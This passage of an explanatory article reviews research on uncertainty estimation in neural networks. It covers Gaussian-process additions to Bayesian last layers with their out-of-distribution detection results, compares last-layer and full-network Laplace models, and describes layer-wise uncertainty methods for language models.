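The Gaussian process has little effect close to the data, but unfamiliar images often lie close to familiar ones in raw pixel space. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore also apply the kernel to the outputs of the hidden layers, where the two may be farther apart. They choose the size of the added variance using either the log-likelihood on validation images or a criterion that also rewards low confidence on synthetic noise images.

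They tested this version on four image collections. As they multiplied the pixel values by larger numbers, the confidence fell to 1/C, as predicted. Using the model's low confidence to detect images from other collections is a more practical test. The table gives the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, averaged over five other collections. The base model is Bayesian in its last layer only, and the ensemble combines several separately trained networks.

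| Training images | Base model | Process, validation images | Process, noise images too | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 24.8% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 23.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 29.8% | 29.6% | 24.2% | 51.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 15.7% | 13.8% | 9.6% | 11.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 69.5% | 65.8% | 63.0% | 74.7% |

The gain was large for handwritten digits and modest for the others. The proof covers inputs that go to infinity, but pixel values are bounded, so it does not explain these gains. The gains depend on how far the hidden layers separate familiar from unfamiliar images, which training does not guarantee. Using the noise images also made the confidence on ordinary test images slightly less well calibrated, because a single scale for the added variance cannot be large for unfamiliar images and small for familiar ones nearby.

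### Is the last layer enough?

Bayesian last layers remain in use because they require little computation. The Laplace approximation, which Kristiadi and colleagues used for their base model, can be added to any trained network. It puts a Gaussian on the weights, centred at their trained values, with a width that depends on how sharply the training loss curves there. The variational Bayesian last layer, introduced in 2024, learns the Gaussian during training and gives its predictive distribution in a single pass through the network. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, notes that the main limitation of the Laplace version is that it ignores uncertainty about the features.

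*Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this limitation matters by comparing the last-layer model with one that includes every weight in the network. The larger model approximates the output as linear in all the weights, so it is also Bayesian linear regression. It has one feature per weight, the derivative of the output with respect to that weight.

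On nine regression data sets, the full and last-layer models had similar accuracy, log-likelihood and calibration. With image networks trained on collections as large as ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images, they were also about equally good at detecting errors and unfamiliar images, although ensembles did best where they were computationally feasible. In another test, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 with 124 million weights, judged whether film reviews were positive. The models were scored on how well their uncertainty separated wrong answers from right ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The full model scored 0.84 and the last-layer model 0.82, a difference within the variation between runs, but the last-layer model took 16 minutes instead of two and a half hours.

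The experiments support a narrower claim than Wilson and colleagues' conclusion that uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features, not from the features themselves. Both models take their features from the same trained network, so both can miss uncertainty where training left those features too similar. The scores for images and text also measure only whether uncertainty is higher for errors or unfamiliar inputs, not whether it is large enough.

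The evidence on uncertainty in gaps between observations is mixed. In Wilson and colleagues' example with a cubic curve and one input, both models became more uncertain away from the observations. In a similar example, Thakur and colleagues found that a model including every weight was uncertain in the gap, while the ordinary neural linear model was not. With small networks and a single input, differences in training could explain the conflicting results.

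Results from larger language models also suggest that earlier layers can matter. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) applies the Laplace approach to layers throughout a language model that routes each word through a few of many specialized subnetworks. In one experiment, it excluded a quarter of the layers at a time from the Laplace approach and measured calibration on science questions. The earliest quarter contributed most to calibration. The questions were like those used for fine-tuning, so the experiment did not test extrapolation.

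*Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) uses Bayesian linear regression to predict each layer's internal state from the previous layer's. It fits separate models for correct and incorrect answers, then combines their likelihoods across layers to score whether a new answer is correct. Using only the states for the answer worked better than averaging over the question as well. Because the models are fitted to labelled answers, the score's reliability on unfamiliar questions depends on whether the states that accompany errors there resemble those in the training examples.
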